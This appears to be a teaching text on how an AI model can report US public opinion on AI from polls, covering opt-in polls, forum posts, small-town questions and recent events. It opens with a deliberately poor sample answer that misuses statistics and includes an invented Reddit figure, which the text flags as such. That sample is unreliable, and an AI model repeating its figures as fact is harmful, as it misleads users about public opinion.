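> Americans are overwhelmingly worried about AI. Five news sites report that 57% of Americans think it is bad for society and only 9% are hopeful. Worry has risen 11% in a year. A June survey showed that Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned. Reddit discussions confirm this, as around 80% of users express fear. These polls included thousands of people and have a margin of error of just 2 points, so the figures are reliable, although opinions may vary.

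Apart from the Reddit figure, which is invented for this example, every number comes from a real survey. A better answer would be:

> Americans are more worried than excited about AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 randomly selected US adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Other wordings could put the worried share anywhere from about 35% to 60%, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all six random-sample surveys compared. People are less negative about AI's effect on them personally. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 50% called it good for them and 49% bad.

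| Poor answer | Problem | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Overwhelmingly worried" | Hides the 37% who feel both equally | Gives all three of Pew's main answers |
| "Five news sites" | Counts one poll five times | Names the pollsters, and would link to their own releases |
| 57% against 9% | Takes each side from a different question | Takes both sides from the same question |
| "Only 9% are hopeful" | Pew asked about excitement | Keeps Pew's word, "excited" |
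| "Risen 11%" | Confuses points with per cent, and takes the trend from a third poll | Leaves out the trend, which the user did not ask about |
| "A survey in June" | Uses results from an earlier year, with no pollster | Gives the month, year, pollster and population |
| 80% of Reddit users | Treats posts as a measure of opinion | Uses no posts |
| "Margin of error of just 2 points" | Covers only chance | Gives a range that allows for wording |
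| "Opinions may vary" | Does not tell the reader what is uncertain or why | Names wording as the main cause |
| Nothing on personal effects | Suggests that people are gloomy about everything | Adds the even split |

The good answer is about as long as the poor one, but it includes the range and the result on personal effects in place of padding.

### If only opt-in polls existed

Without random samples, the answer would be much less certain. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July HarrisX poll in which 56% of voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. The page doesn't give the question wording or explain how HarrisX found its respondents, so a model should treat the poll as opt-in. An April poll of randomly selected registered voters (Fox News, 2026) found that 54% viewed AI unfavourably. A model that had only the HarrisX poll would probably be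 wrong about whether more voters view AI favourably or unfavourably.

The strongest statement the model could make is "Opt-in polls disagree. YouGov found in spring 2026 that more US adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be negative (46%) than positive (31%), but HarrisX found in July that most voters had a favourable view." The model should not average the two results, because the polls asked different things.

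A model should not give a figure from a poll whose wording it cannot find, or for a rare answer. In a CBS News (2026) poll, 18% expected AI to increase the number of jobs, compared with 5% in Pew's June survey and 7% in YouGov's spring one. CBS listed no "not sure" answer, which may explain the difference, and bogus respondents could have added to it. The common answer, that AI would reduce the number of jobs, got similar shares in the CBS poll (65%) and YouGov's (64%). From the CBS poll alone, a model could tell the user that most people expect fewer jobs, but it should not say what percentage expect more.

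### If only posts existed

Suppose the model finds 1,000 posts about AI and 70% of them express worry. If at most 20% of the posts were fake, and neither side posted more than three times as often as the other, between 36% and 95% of the public would be worried. In practice the model would be guessing the limits on fake posts and posting rates, and without those limits the range is 0% to 100%.

The strongest statement the evidence supports is therefore about the posts: "Of 1,000 posts on this forum in November, 70% expressed worry about AI, most often about jobs. Some of the posts may be fake, and together they do not show what share of Americans is worried about AI." The model should give no figure for the public and should not write "most Americans", since that also claims a share, namely more than half.

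### If the question is about a small town

Pew's June survey included about one in 75,000 US adults. Seven out of eight surveys of that size would include nobody from a town with 10,000 adults.

Adjusting the national figure for the town's population is of limited help, because two surveys found opposite patterns among older people. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned age group, at 59%. In Annenberg's, they were the least negative, at 30%. A model adjusting for a town full of retirees would therefore raise its estimate if it used Pew's survey and lower it if it used Annenberg's.

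If the town is debating a data centre, the strongest answer the evidence supports would be: "No poll of the town is available. Nationally, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area in summer 2026, but opinion in a town with an actual proposal could be very different." The model should give no figure for the town until someone surveys a random sample of residents or the town holds a vote.

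### If the event happened yesterday

Good polls take time. Quinnipiac's March survey, the October poll by ABC News and its partners, and the September survey that Labow reported took 11 to 14 days from the first interview to publication. Some polls are faster, but a model should still check the interview dates, because a poll published today may have finished its interviews before yesterday's event.

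An older poll can still provide a baseline. Broad views of AI have been fairly steady. In Quinnipiac's surveys, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in March and 53% in September, despite warnings about rogue AI agents shortly before the second survey. Narrower views can change faster. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys. Opposition rose by about as much among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, so a change in who took part does not explain the rise.

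At most, the model could say, "No poll has measured the reaction yet. In June, before this happened, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI." It should give no figure for the reaction until it finds a suitable poll whose interviews began after the event. The number of angry posts overnight is not a substitute, because an event that angers people also changes who posts.
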